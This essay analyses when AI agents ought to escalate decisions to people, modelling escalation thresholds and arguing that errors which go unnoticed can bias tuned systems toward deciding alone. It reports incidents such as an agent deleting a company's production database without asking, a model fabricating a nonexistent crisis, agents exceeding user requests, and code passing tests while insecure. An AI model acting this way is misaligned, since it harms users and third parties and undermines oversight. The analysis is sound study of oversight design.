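# Visible Interruptions and Silent Errors: Does Unequal Visibility Make AI Systems Escalate Too Little?

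## What does it mean for an AI system to escalate, and when should it?

An AI system escalates when it passes a decision to a person or a review body instead of making it alone. Suppose an online shop uses an assistant built on a large language model for customer service. A customer writes that her lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. She ordered two lamps, one for £15 and one for £60, and the assistant can issue refunds. It can ask which lamp she means, or it can refund the more likely one and close the conversation. If she sent a photograph that makes the answer obvious, asking wastes her time, and she notices. If the assistant refunds the wrong lamp, it may be weeks before anyone finds the mistake.

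This choice mattered less for earlier chatbots, because users could read a poor answer and reject it. It matters more for agents, which are language models with tools for sending email, editing files or spending money. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes the change as a reversal of roles, from a model supporting a human who acts to humans helping to support a model that acts. The worry is that people notice interruptions but miss many of the errors, so a system tuned on their reactions will drift towards deciding alone. To judge that worry, one first needs to know how often a well-designed system would escalate.

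### Four forms of escalation

An AI system can ask the user a clarifying question to get a missing fact, then continue on its own. It can also use an approval prompt, which shows the user a plan and waits for them to approve it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example of an approval prompt in which a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant lists the flights, the hotel nights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for confirmation before it books anything.

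A hand-off gives the whole matter to a member of staff. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* names two occasions for human intervention. One is repeated failure, such as when the agent still does not understand the customer after several attempts. The other is an action that is sensitive, irreversible or costly, such as a large refund. The last form is referral to a review body or a collective procedure, such as a complaints panel or a vote among several reviewers. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, comes close to this in guidance that allows for approval by more than one reviewer when an agent is about to move money, delete data or write to outsiders.

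These forms of escalation take quite different amounts of people's time. A question takes the customer ten seconds, while a panel may take several people an afternoon, so the same system can be right to ask questions readily but rarely refer a case to a panel.

When a system makes a decision without any of them, the decision is silent, whether right or wrong. "Silent" means only that nobody else had a say beforehand. For example, when a user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to assume the city in New York, answer, and invite a correction. That decision is still silent, but a mistake would do little harm because the user can see the assumption and correct it.

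### Who sets the threshold

The escalation threshold is the risk of being wrong above which a system escalates. Every system that can either act or ask has one in effect, even if nobody has specified it as a number, and several parties influence it.

Training is the first influence on a model's threshold for escalating. OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks the model to weigh the consequences of wrong assumptions against the inconvenience of asking, to look for missing information in files or on the web before asking the user, and in most cases to attempt the task. (This is the October 2025 edition. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists none to this rule.) But the document is a target, and OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can lag behind the text and can even teach behaviour that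 conflicts with it. A trained model's threshold may therefore not match what anyone said they intended.

Developers who build on the model can change when it asks questions, because the rule about asking is only a guideline, which a developer or user can override even implicitly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model to translate some Python code into JavaScript and output only valid code. The model should then choose a runtime environment itself instead of asking which one the developer has in mind.

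The product team adds points around the model where the system must stop. OpenAI advises such teams to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, using criteria such as reversibility and financial impact, and to have a high rating trigger a check or a human decision. AWS's baseline lets an agent read data freely but requires a reviewer even for low-risk changes. Finally, the user's settings can affect when the system stops. If a programmer switches on "auto-apply code" in a coding application, changes go directly into the editor without a prompt. AWS describes a similar arrangement for organisations, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later operations that fit it go ahead without new approval.

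Stops added by the product team cannot always make up for a model that asks too little. The shop's engineers can force a pause before every refund above £50, because ordinary software can recognise a refund and its amount. But they cannot easily make the system ask which lamp is meant, because only the model can detect that there are two. Clarifying questions therefore probably depend more on training than other forms of escalation do.

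### The threshold follows from two costs

A system over-escalates when it escalates a decision even though the burden of doing so outweighs the expected harm it prevents. It under-escalates when it decides alone even though the expected harm outweighs the burden of escalating.

Write c_e for the cost of escalating, c_w for the cost of a wrong silent decision, and r for the risk, meaning the probability that the decision would be wrong if the system took it alone. Assume for the moment that the reviewer, the person or body who receives the decision, always gets it right. Escalating then costs c_e whatever happens. Deciding alone costs nothing if the decision is right and c_w if it is wrong, which comes to r × c_w on average. Escalation is the cheaper course when r × c_w is greater than c_e, and so the rule is to escalate when

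r > c_e / c_w.

Suppose asking about the lamps causes a loss of 1 unit and a wrong refund causes a loss of 20. The threshold for asking is then a 1/20, or 5%, risk of error. At a 2% risk, the expected loss from error is 0.4, which is less than the loss from asking, so the assistant should pay the refund without asking. At a 10% risk, the expected loss rises to 2, and it should ask. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so losses of 5 and 100 give the same threshold.

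*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves an equivalent result and also measures the thresholds of eight language models. It defines confidence as the probability p that the system is right, and shows that expected cost is lowest when the system escalates below a confidence of τ = 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the labour cost of involving the human. Since risk is 1 − p, escalating when confidence is below 95% is the same as escalating when risk is above 5%.

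The idea of the proof is to raise any threshold t slightly and compare what this saves with what it adds. The change affects only decisions whose risk is right at t, which the system used to escalate and now makes alone. Each of these saves c_e and adds t × c_w in expected error. The saving is larger when t is below c_e/c_w and smaller when t is above it, so the total cost is lowest at c_e/c_w. This is the only minimum provided that decisions of about that risk occur; a system that never meets a risk between 3% and 8% would do equally well with any threshold in that gap.

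Raising a threshold on confidence makes an AI system escalate more often, while raising a threshold on risk makes it escalate less often. If the threshold is on risk, an upward bias therefore makes the system decide alone too often.

The formula can also show how much worse a rule of thumb assumes an error is than an interruption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a medical agent should escalate when its estimated probability of success falls below 0.9, and an agent that summarises content when it falls below 0.5. These are risk thresholds of 10% and 50%. If the reviewer is reliable, they imply that a wrong medical decision is ten times as bad as an interruption, and a bad summary twice as bad. Ten seems low when the interruption takes only a few minutes of a clinician's time; a factor of one hundred would lower the threshold to 1%. The guide is right to set a stricter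 threshold for medical decisions, but its numbers are hardly calibrated.

Rules based on the type of action depend on c_w but not on r. A rule that requires a pause before every large refund, for example, applies even when there is no doubt about the refund. Such rules can still be sensible where the stakes are high and nobody trusts the system's estimate of its own risk. OpenAI recommends oversight of high-risk actions only until confidence in the agent's reliability has grown.

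### Why some silent errors are acceptable

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 1,000 refunds, each with a 2% risk of error. It will get about 20 wrong, at a total cost of 400. Asking about all 1,000 would prevent those errors but cost 1,000. The 20 errors are acceptable in the sense that preventing them would cost more than they do.

The right number of escalations is not zero either. If the 1,000 refunds each carried a risk of 10%, deciding alone would cost about 2,000 and asking would cost 1,000. In about 900 of those cases, the customer's answer would confirm the assistant's first guess. Those questions are still not over-escalation, because the definition depends on the risk at the time of the decision, not on the outcome. For the same reason, a silent decision that proves wrong is not necessarily under-escalation. With a threshold of 5%, a policy that asks exactly when it should will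 produce many questions that look needless afterwards, so a complaint about one of them is weak evidence that the policy is wrong.

All of this assumes that someone can quantify the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their model treats them as known and fixed, though in practice both may be uncertain or vary with context. Both costs also have to be counted in full. The cost of escalating includes the user's time, the reviewer's labour and the delay, while the cost of a wrong silent decision includes harm to people who neither use nor operate the system. A signal that captures only part of either cost will set the threshold in the wrong place.

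### When the reviewer can err

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's preference as the truth, so the reviewer in their model cannot be mistaken. In practice, a customer may misremember which lamp broke, or a tired member of staff may approve the wrong refund. The wrong decision then incurs c_w even though the system escalated, so escalation is worth less than the simple rule implies.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, supplies the correction. His paper concerns a small "junior" language model that can pass a task to a stronger "senior" one, but the arithmetic holds equally for a human reviewer. Let q be the probability that the reviewer decides correctly. Escalating now costs c_e + (1 − q) × c_w, the price of the interruption plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Deciding alone still costs r × c_w. The system should escalate when

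r > c_e / c_w + (1 − q).

The threshold for escalating rises by the reviewer's error rate. If an interruption counts as a loss of 1, an error counts as a loss of 20, and the reviewer errs 3% of the time, the threshold rises from 5% to 8%. At a risk of exactly 8%, escalating and acting alone both have an expected loss of 1.6.

Raising the threshold to allow for a fallible reviewer is correct, but overconfidence can have the same effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a system overrates its own accuracy by a constant amount, its threshold is off by that amount. If the reviewer is perfect but the system is overconfident by three percentage points, it will escalate only above a true risk of 8%, instead of the correct 5%. Counting escalations would not distinguish this system from one that correctly allows for a fallible reviewer.

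The weak point of the correction is that it treats q, the reviewer's error rate, as constant. Shaikh points this out himself, and his test on 257 programming tasks shows the problem. The senior model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the junior had failed, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. These figures imply that it failed only about 6 of the 160 that the junior had solved. The benefit of escalation depends separately on how often the reviewer corrects a wrong decision and how often it spoils a right one. With costs of 1 and 20, these two rates put the threshold at about 15%. A designer who used only the reviewer's overall error rate of 19% would set it much too high, at 24%. The figures come from one pair of models and a single run, so the 15% can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* builds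 this point into its rule, in which the agent seeks help according to the "value of support", meaning whether help would materially improve on what the agent would have produced alone.

The choice also depends on timing, because a system can often learn more before it decides whether to escalate. For example, the assistant can open the customer's photograph first. Shaikh simulated tasks of 40 steps in which each step brought new evidence about whether the junior would succeed. A rule that handed a task over as soon as that looked better than finishing alone escalated 68% of the tasks, most of them at the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were correct. A policy that also accounted for the value of waiting escalated 40%, got 96.0% correct, and used less computation. The simulation was built to satisfy his modelling assumptions, so it is weak evidence about real models, but it does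 show why escalating early can be over-escalation even when the risk at that moment is high.

The reviewer's reliability also depends on the threshold, because lowering it to catch more errors can make the reviewer less attentive. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could habituate users to approving everything automatically. If a user clicks "yes" without reading, the approval prompt takes up the user's time without preventing any errors, however high the risk.

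## Who notices an unnecessary interruption, and who notices a silent wrong decision?

An unnecessary interruption and a silent wrong decision can be equally harmful but differ greatly in who notices them. Who notices depends on when the harm occurs, who bears it, whether anyone can trace it to the decision, and whether there is a record of it.

When the shop's assistant asks a needless question about the lamps, the customer sees it on her screen and knows at once why she has lost ten seconds. The software routinely logs the question, her answer and the time between them. If she gives up and closes the window, it logs that too.

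Now suppose the assistant refunds £15 for one lamp when the £60 one had broken. The customer may notice if she checks her bank statement. If the assistant instead refunds £60 for the £15 lamp, the shop loses £45 and finds out only if somebody compares refunds with returned goods. By then the cause is uncertain, since the customer may have described the lamp badly or the warehouse may have mislabelled it. A wrong refund looks like a right one in the log, and a metric that counts a customer's silence as success would score an unreported error as a good outcome.

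Engineers face the same problem in ordinary software. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, separates "loud" failures, such as crashes and error codes, from "silent" ones, in which the server returns a success code and passes every health check but the output is wrong. It argues that issue trackers and reliability metrics under-represent silent failures because most deployments cannot detect them. The catalogue has only two silent entries, which is consistent with this argument but also with silent failures being rare.

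Watching an agent closely only partly helps people notice its silent errors. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could review, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and were much less sure what an agent had decided or what data it had used behind the scenes. Users can always see a permission request.

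### Three ways the costs can fall

The two errors are closest in visibility when the same user experiences both right away. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to chart last quarter's sales, and the assistant is unsure whether she means the calendar quarter or the financial one. If it asks, she loses ten seconds. If it guesses wrong, she sees the wrong months on the chart, corrects it and loses a minute. She can compare the two annoyances herself, and any rating she gives will reflect both.

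In other cases, the error reaches the same user, but months later. A freelancer has an assistant sort her expenses for her tax return, and it classes a laptop as a cost she can deduct in full this year. It could have asked how much she uses the laptop privately. Eleven months later, the tax office writes to her about the deduction. She rated the conversation long ago, probably well, since it was quick. She may also blame herself or her accountant. If she does remember the assistant and complains, the company will already have replaced the model.

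The imbalance is greatest when the user bears the delay and a third party, who neither uses nor operates the system, bears the error. Suppose caseworkers at a housing association use an assistant to process applications for flats. One applicant describes a medical need, but her doctor's letter is vague. The assistant can refer the case to the allocations panel, which meets every two weeks, or it can put her in a lower priority band and close the file. A referral leaves the caseworker with an open file and a report to write. A wrong decision may leave the applicant waiting another year for a flat. She cannot rate the assistant, and she probably does not know that a panel could have heard her case. Because the housing shortage explains most long waits, she may assume it explains hers.

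An appeal procedure would reveal some of these errors, but only to applicants who suspect one. It would not help if the assistant had erred in her favour, because the loser would be the next person on the list, who has no reason to look at her file. If the assistant is slightly too strict about vague letters, the harm may also be spread across forty applicants who each drop a few places and have little to complain about.

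Cases like this are typical of decisions that belong before a collective body. Organisations set up allocations panels and ethics committees largely because some decisions affect people other than the one who wants an answer. For the same reason, the user doesn't see the harm when such a decision is wrong. A panel is also usually the slowest form of escalation, so the user sees an unusually long delay if the case is escalated and almost no harm if it isn't.

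### How long silent failures last in one system

It is hard to measure how long such errors stay hidden because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, gives a detailed record from one system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends digests and alerts over WhatsApp and Discord. It had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system failed in live use while every automated indicator stayed green. Wu included only incidents with a completed post-mortem, a written analysis of the causes. The incidents fall into five classes by how the error escaped notice.

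| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A messaging app folded long messages at an undocumented length, which changed what the user saw |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert that arrived gave no usable cause |
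| Fabrication by a language model | 4 | Error messages leaked into a model's input, and it wrote an analysis of a platform crisis that had not happened |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days while the same security rule that blocked them also blocked the tools used to investigate |

The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant's replies were lost on the way to the user, although every component worked as designed. A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, sometimes just because a digest looked shallow. The automated tests found almost none, but Wu points out that this is partly by construction, since a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. A review of the first 15 incidents gives stronger evidence. The checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, although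 the checks added afterwards would have blocked 13 from recurring.

The study covers one system over eight weeks, which Wu designed and runs. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped build the system, co-wrote the post-mortems and drafted the paper. No independent person checked the classification. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The study also leaves out failures that were still silent when it ended, so the longest silences could be longer than 60 days.

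Most of these failures also differ from the silent decisions at issue here because they are software faults, and a clarifying question would not have repaired the backups. The fabrications come closest, because a model produced confident text when it should have reported that its data were missing. Wu's study is therefore evidence about how long an error can go unrecorded, but it provides little evidence about how often systems fail to escalate. Even so, the conditions were favourable for noticing errors because, unlike an applicant for a flat, the person who read the digests owned the system and could repair it.

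Other work suggests that the problem isn't limited to this assistant. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-focused tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, a category centred on code that passes its tests without meeting security requirements. A study by Pandey, which *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) summarises, looked at seven ways agents fail in production and found that no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

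### Asking too often has hidden costs too

The comparison so far covers only the harm that users feel at the time of an interruption. Frequent interruptions also change how people respond to later ones, and that harm is much harder to see.

OpenAI warns about the habit of automatic approval, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats as part of a wider "oversight saturation" that can set in long before any particular failure gets past the reviewer. Developers may not notice it either, because they largely judge agents by task outcomes such as speed and accuracy, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewers who tire as their load grows. Escalating everything let through more dangerous actions than escalating somewhat less, though this result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed.

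In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, and another had a model review them. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent still carried out 148 excessive actions in this group, and a person had approved 133 of them.

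Escalating an action clearly did not guarantee that the person checked it. The people who had to judge all 18 actions blocked more of the excessive ones than the rule-writers did, by 20 percentage points, even though the rule-writers saw only about 11 prompts each, so fatigue is not the obvious explanation. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, or perhaps people who had written a rule felt that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. A careless approval leaves the same record as a careful one, so approval rates are a poor measure of how well a prompt works.

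*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Anthropic's measurements of deployed agents, which suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. These users may have moved their attention to where they think it is useful.

Other users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how frequent prompts lead people to turn on a "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs unchecked. If the agent then deletes the wrong folder, anyone who investigates will see that it did not ask first, but will probably not record that too many earlier prompts helped cause the loss.

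### Questions that compete for one person

A needless question can also delay a necessary one. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* with several agents that share one human. In their running example, a procurement manager has one agent for each purchase, and each agent lacks a specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old orders for the missing fact, do work that does not depend on it, or ask the manager, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

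In the simplest case, a single agent has finished everything else. The best policy then has two thresholds, both measured in failed searches rather than risk. The first determines when the agent should stop searching and ask. The second determines when it should stop searching while it waits for a reply.

To find the second, suppose there is a 60% chance that the old orders contain the answer, and a 50% chance that any one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

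g = (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5^k) / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5^k).

The denominator is the probability that k searches all fail, either because the answer is not there (0.4) or because they all missed it. The numerator is the probability that they all missed it and the next search finds it. The chance that the next search succeeds starts at 30% and falls to about 4% after four failures and 2% after five.

Suppose a period of delay and the manager's time to answer each count as a loss of 1, and she is available in half of all periods. A successful search saves her time and an average wait of two periods, for a total benefit of 3. If a search counts as a loss of 0.1, it is worth doing as long as g is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%. The waiting agent should therefore stop searching after five failures.

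Before the agent has asked, a successful search also saves the cost of interrupting the manager, so the threshold for asking rises with that cost. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. At a cost of 8, it should ask after three failed searches and keep searching while it waits. At a cost of 60, it should search six times before asking, which is more than the number of failures after which a waiting agent would stop searching. Either threshold can therefore come first, depending on the cost of interrupting.

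When several agents share a manager, each question can also delay the other agents. Suppose two agents are stuck until the manager answers them, and each period of delay does 4 units of harm for one task and 1 unit for the other. She should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, which does 2 units of harm. If the first question was unnecessary, over-escalation caused that wait, but the person who wants the second task finished sees only a slow agent.

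The effect is small for someone with a few agents. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of 864 batches of three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for these delays cost on average 1.1% less than one that ignored them. The reduction was 12.1% in a separate simulation with 48 tasks. They also show that counting an agent's questions is a poor way to judge it. An agent with other work left should sometimes ask sooner, because the manager can reply while it works.

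The agents in this model never act on a guess, and every answer they receive is correct, so the model contains no silent errors. It can measure the burden of an unnecessary question but not how that burden compares with the harm of deciding alone.

### Errors that users notice at once

A second weakness in the premise is that some silent decisions cause obvious damage. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect a car. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, quotes the agent's later statement that it should have asked first, but cautions that the founder's account relies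 heavily on the model's own diagnosis. The hosting provider eventually restored the data. A rental business cannot run for long without its bookings, so it will notice an error like this without an audit.

Zhong and colleagues gathered broader evidence from 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In the reports that showed whether the user was aware of the harm, 83% of users had noticed it immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% remained unaware. These figures are strong evidence against the idea that silent errors generally stay hidden.

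However, they probably overstate how visible such errors are. People rarely post about damage they have not noticed, and the 8% are in the collection only because security researchers reported them, typically after an agent had leaked passwords or keys. Missing files are also easier to spot than a wrong priority band. Even when people notice an error, they can't always repair it. Where the reports made clear whether the harm could be undone, 40% of it was at least partly permanent.

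### Where the asymmetry holds

The difference in timing holds for errors that leave a plausible result, such as a tidy tax return or a closed file, but it largely disappears when the error stops something from working. It also doesn't always matter that the victim is a third party. The people waiting for their rental cars were not PocketOS's customers, but they could complain at the counter, and the rental firms could complain to PocketOS. The housing applicant can't complain because she doesn't know that anything went wrong.

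The immediate annoyance of a question is the only cost that is easy to trace to its cause. A manager who has stopped reading prompts cannot say which of them wore her out. The difference in visibility holds up best in the records. Software logs every escalation automatically, but it cannot mark a silent decision as wrong until somebody finds the error. Even for escalations, the log shows only that the interruption happened, not how carefully the reviewer read the prompt.

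Both errors therefore have effects that users don't immediately see, and a system tuned on users' immediate reactions will miss those effects. The imbalance in visibility should be small for the analyst's chart and large for the housing panel, where the user notices a delay but a wrong decision harms the applicant. But a needless referral also makes every other applicant on the panel's list wait longer, and none of the applicants rate the assistant.

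## How would unequal visibility change where the threshold is set?

People tune AI systems using signals such as ratings, complaints or abandoned conversations, which may include only part of each cost. The counted share is the fraction of a real cost that shows up in the signal. The counted share is v_e for escalation costs and v_w for the costs of wrong silent decisions. If the shop notices all the annoyance its assistant's questions cause but learns of only one wrong refund in four, v_e is 1 and v_w is 1/4.

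With the full costs, the assistant should escalate when the risk r is above c_e/c_w. Going by the signal, escalating appears to cost v_e × c_e, and deciding alone appears to cost r × v_w × c_w on average. Escalation therefore looks cheaper when

r > (v_e / v_w) × (c_e / c_w).

The threshold that minimises the counted cost is the right threshold multiplied by v_e/v_w, so it is too high exactly when v_e exceeds v_w. If the two shares are equal, the threshold is right, even if the signal misses nine tenths of both costs. Showing a bias therefore takes evidence that people notice a larger share of the cost of escalating than of the cost of silent errors, and not just evidence that many silent errors go unnoticed.

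Some of the cost of asking also goes unnoticed, such as the mistakes a reviewer makes after being tired out by earlier prompts, as in Turan's simulation. If half of the cost goes unnoticed, v_e is 1/2, and with v_w at 1/4 the threshold doubles instead of quadrupling.

### A metric that improves as outcomes get worse

Suppose, as before, that a question costs 1 unit and a wrong refund costs 20, so the right threshold is 5%. The assistant's decisions have risks of error spread evenly from 0 to 40%, and the person who answers its questions is always right. The signal includes the full cost of questions but only a quarter of the cost of errors. A wrong refund therefore appears to cost 5 units, and the threshold that looks best is 1/5, or 20%.

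For a threshold t between 0 and 40%, a fraction t/0.4 of decisions are silent, and their average risk is t/2. The true cost per decision is

1 − t/0.4 + 20 × (t/0.4) × (t/2) = 1 − 2.5t + 25t².

The counted cost has the same form, but with 6.25t² in place of 25t², because the signal includes only a quarter of the error cost.

| Policy | Questions per 1,000 decisions | Wrong silent decisions per 1,000 | True cost per decision | Counted cost per decision |
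|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5% | 875 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Threshold of 20% | 500 | 50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving the threshold from 5% to 20% raises the true cost by 60% but lowers the counted cost by 16%. A team watching the dashboard would see fewer questions and a better overall score, so it would have no reason to reverse the change. The policy that scores best on the dashboard has a higher true cost than asking every time, which scores worst.

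The whole difference comes from the 375 decisions in every 1,000 whose risk lies between 5% and 20%. Their average risk is 12.5%, so making one of them silently saves 1 unit and adds 2.5 units of expected error on average. Only about 0.6 of those 2.5 units show up in the signal, so the average decision appears to save about 0.4 units when it actually loses 1.5.

A small bias does much less damage than a large one, because the extra loss grows with the square of the distance from the right threshold. If the signal included three quarters of the loss from errors, the threshold would be 6.7% and the true loss would rise by less than 1%. If it included half, the threshold would be 10%, and the system would do no better than one that always asks.

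The simple multiplication holds only for a reliable reviewer. If the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, and the signal picks up the reviewer's errors as poorly as it picks up the system's own, the right threshold is 8% but the chosen threshold is 23%. The reviewer's error rate adds 3 points to both thresholds, and only the other 5 points are multiplied by four.

The bias can reverse if escalating saves work. The general form of Shaikh's rule, in which a junior model can hand its task to a senior one, compares the cost of handing over with the cost of the steps the junior would still have to run. Suppose the hand-over costs 1 unit, the remaining steps would cost 2, an error costs 20, and the senior errs 10% of the time. The junior should hand over when its own risk of error is above 10% − 1/20, or 5%. If only a quarter of the error cost counts, the threshold becomes 10% − 1/5, which is below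 zero, so the junior hands over everything. Undercounting errors favours whichever option has the lower cost when errors are left out, which is usually deciding alone if the reviewer is human.

### Officials who answer to complaints

Economists studied a similar problem in public offices long before language models. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who must grant or refuse a benefit, such as a residence permit. Her evidence about whether the client qualifies is right with probability q. The client knows whether he qualifies but wants the permit either way. He complains if she wrongly refuses it but keeps quiet if she wrongly grants it. Her superior investigates some cases and penalises her for mistakes the investigations reveal.

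Suppose her evidence is right 80% of the time and, in this case, points to a refusal. If she refuses, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong and the client complains. Her superior investigates every complaint, so her risk of a penalty is 20%. If she grants the permit, there is an 80% chance that she is wrong, but nobody will complain. Her superior spot-checks 20% of approvals, so her risk is 0.8 × 20%, or 16%. She is therefore less likely to be penalized if she grants the permit, even though she believes the client should not have it.

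In general, she will refuse honestly only if

(1 − q) × (share of complaints investigated) ≤ q × (share of approvals checked).

In the example, investigating 100% of complaints and 20% of approvals corrects errors most efficiently if the superior's cost of investigating rises with the square of how often he does it, leaving aside how the official will react. Once he takes her reaction into account, he does better to disregard some valid complaints and check more of the cases that nobody complained about. With these numbers, Prendergast's equations give rates of about 95% for complaints and 24% for approvals. The superior can also make the official take longer over each decision, so that she is more certain when she refuses.

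The housing association's assistant is in a similar position if we treat the caseworker as the "client" and a closed file as the "benefit". The caseworker may complain about a needless referral but has no reason to complain about a wrongly closed file, so v_e is close to 1 and v_w is close to 0.

Prendergast's model fits delayed errors less well, because its client always knows the truth and stays silent when an error suits him. The freelancer with the misclassified laptop didn't know about the error and would have complained at once if she had. The model also leaves out groundless complaints. Its client never protests a correct refusal, since an investigation would only confirm it. But users can give a low rating to a justified question, and no one investigates the rating, so the pressure on an assistant could be stronger than the pressure on the official.

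Prendergast's superior wants the right decision, even if it disappoints the client, whereas a company selling an assistant may simply want satisfied customers. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, an account of this research, describes customer satisfaction as a top priority in the private sector. Such a company might see no problem in the housing case, and so have no motive to look for one.

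In the model, the distortion should be absent when clients want the correct outcome and report every error, because the official then has no reason to favour them. An analyst who gets a chart of the wrong quarter is roughly this kind of client. There is also little distortion when the superior can easily check approvals. Prendergast's example is a car dealer who gives a Mercedes to a customer who paid for a Toyota, which a look at the stock would reveal. The lamp shop could similarly compare refunds with order prices and returned goods, but it is much harder to tell whether a doctor's letter deserved a second reading.

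### What happened when complaints counted for more

In the model, only one person can complain about the official. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021), a study of the Los Angeles Police Department, adds a second. Suspects can complain that an officer used excessive force, and victims can complain that he did nothing. In 1998, after a corruption scandal, the department decided to investigate every complaint internally. In late 2002, facing a backlog of cases, it let commanding officers dismiss complaints they thought frivolous.

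Arrests per reported crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and returned to their original level by 2006. Officers called the new habit "drive and wave". Arrests for narcotics crimes, which usually have no victim to complain, fell by 44% from 1998 to 2001. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, a separate force, showed no such swing, even at stations surrounded by areas under the city police. The reversal and the comparison with the Sheriff's Department make a general change in crime an unlikely explanation.

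In Prendergast's reading, the reform gave more weight to suspects' complaints and left the weight of victims' complaints roughly unchanged. An officer who means to behave properly can still end up in a struggle that looks like misconduct, so the more suspects' complaints count, the more he gains by driving past a suspect. If victims' complaints also count for enough, he stops the suspect anyway, and suspects' complaints only restrain his use of force. The damage comes from the imbalance between the two weights, as it does with v_e and v_w.

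This is good evidence that people avoid the action that attracts complaints. It is weaker evidence that the result was worse overall, because some of the lost arrests may have depended on excessive force. The comparison with an assistant is also imperfect, because an officer who drives past takes no action, whereas an assistant that decides alone settles the matter. In both cases, though, complaints about one course of action can drive people to another, even when the other does more harm.

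### Officials who want to avoid criticism

Prendergast's official fears a penalty, while the official in Leaver (2009), *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, wants to do a good job but also worries about her reputation. She regulates an electricity company and must decide whether to open a review that could lower its prices. She should open one only if the company's costs have fallen. The company knows whether they have, but she has only imperfect evidence. The company makes her mistake public if she opens a review wrongly, but stays quiet if she wrongly does nothing.

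Leaver (2007), the working-paper version, sets out the reasoning in full, and an example with invented numbers can illustrate it. Half of all regulators are able and have evidence that is right 90% of the time, while the other half have evidence that is right 60% of the time. Each regulator knows which kind she is, but her peers and future employers do not. If all regulators follow their evidence, an observer will put the chance that a regulator is able at 60% after a justified review and 20% after a mistaken one. If there is no review, the estimate stays at 50% because the observer has learned nothing.

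A less able regulator whose evidence favours a review can expect her reputation to be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%, or 44%, if she opens it, and 50% if she does nothing. An able regulator can expect 56% from a review, so she opens it. If the less able regulator cares enough about her reputation, she will sometimes do nothing despite her evidence. She will not always do so, because observers would then take any review as proof of ability, which would make reviews attractive to her again.

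The bias disappears from the model if observers learn about both kinds of mistake or about neither. Leaver thus reaches the same condition as the formula with counted shares, by a different argument.

She tests the theory on 99 electric utilities in 39 US states between 1982 and 1990. The regulators, called public utility commissioners, serve fixed terms that vary in length by state. Commissioners with short terms will soon need another job, so they should worry more about their reputations and open fewer reviews when costs are falling. The rival theory, that companies in effect buy regulators' favour, predicts that commissioners with long terms will open fewer of these reviews, because their favour is more valuable to a company.

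The data favoured Leaver's theory. Lengthening the term from five years to six raised the estimated probability of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where the company's costs had fallen most and zero where costs had risen most. In states that shortened their terms, reviews became less frequent immediately after the change. Longer terms were also associated with lower household bills, as the published abstract also reports.

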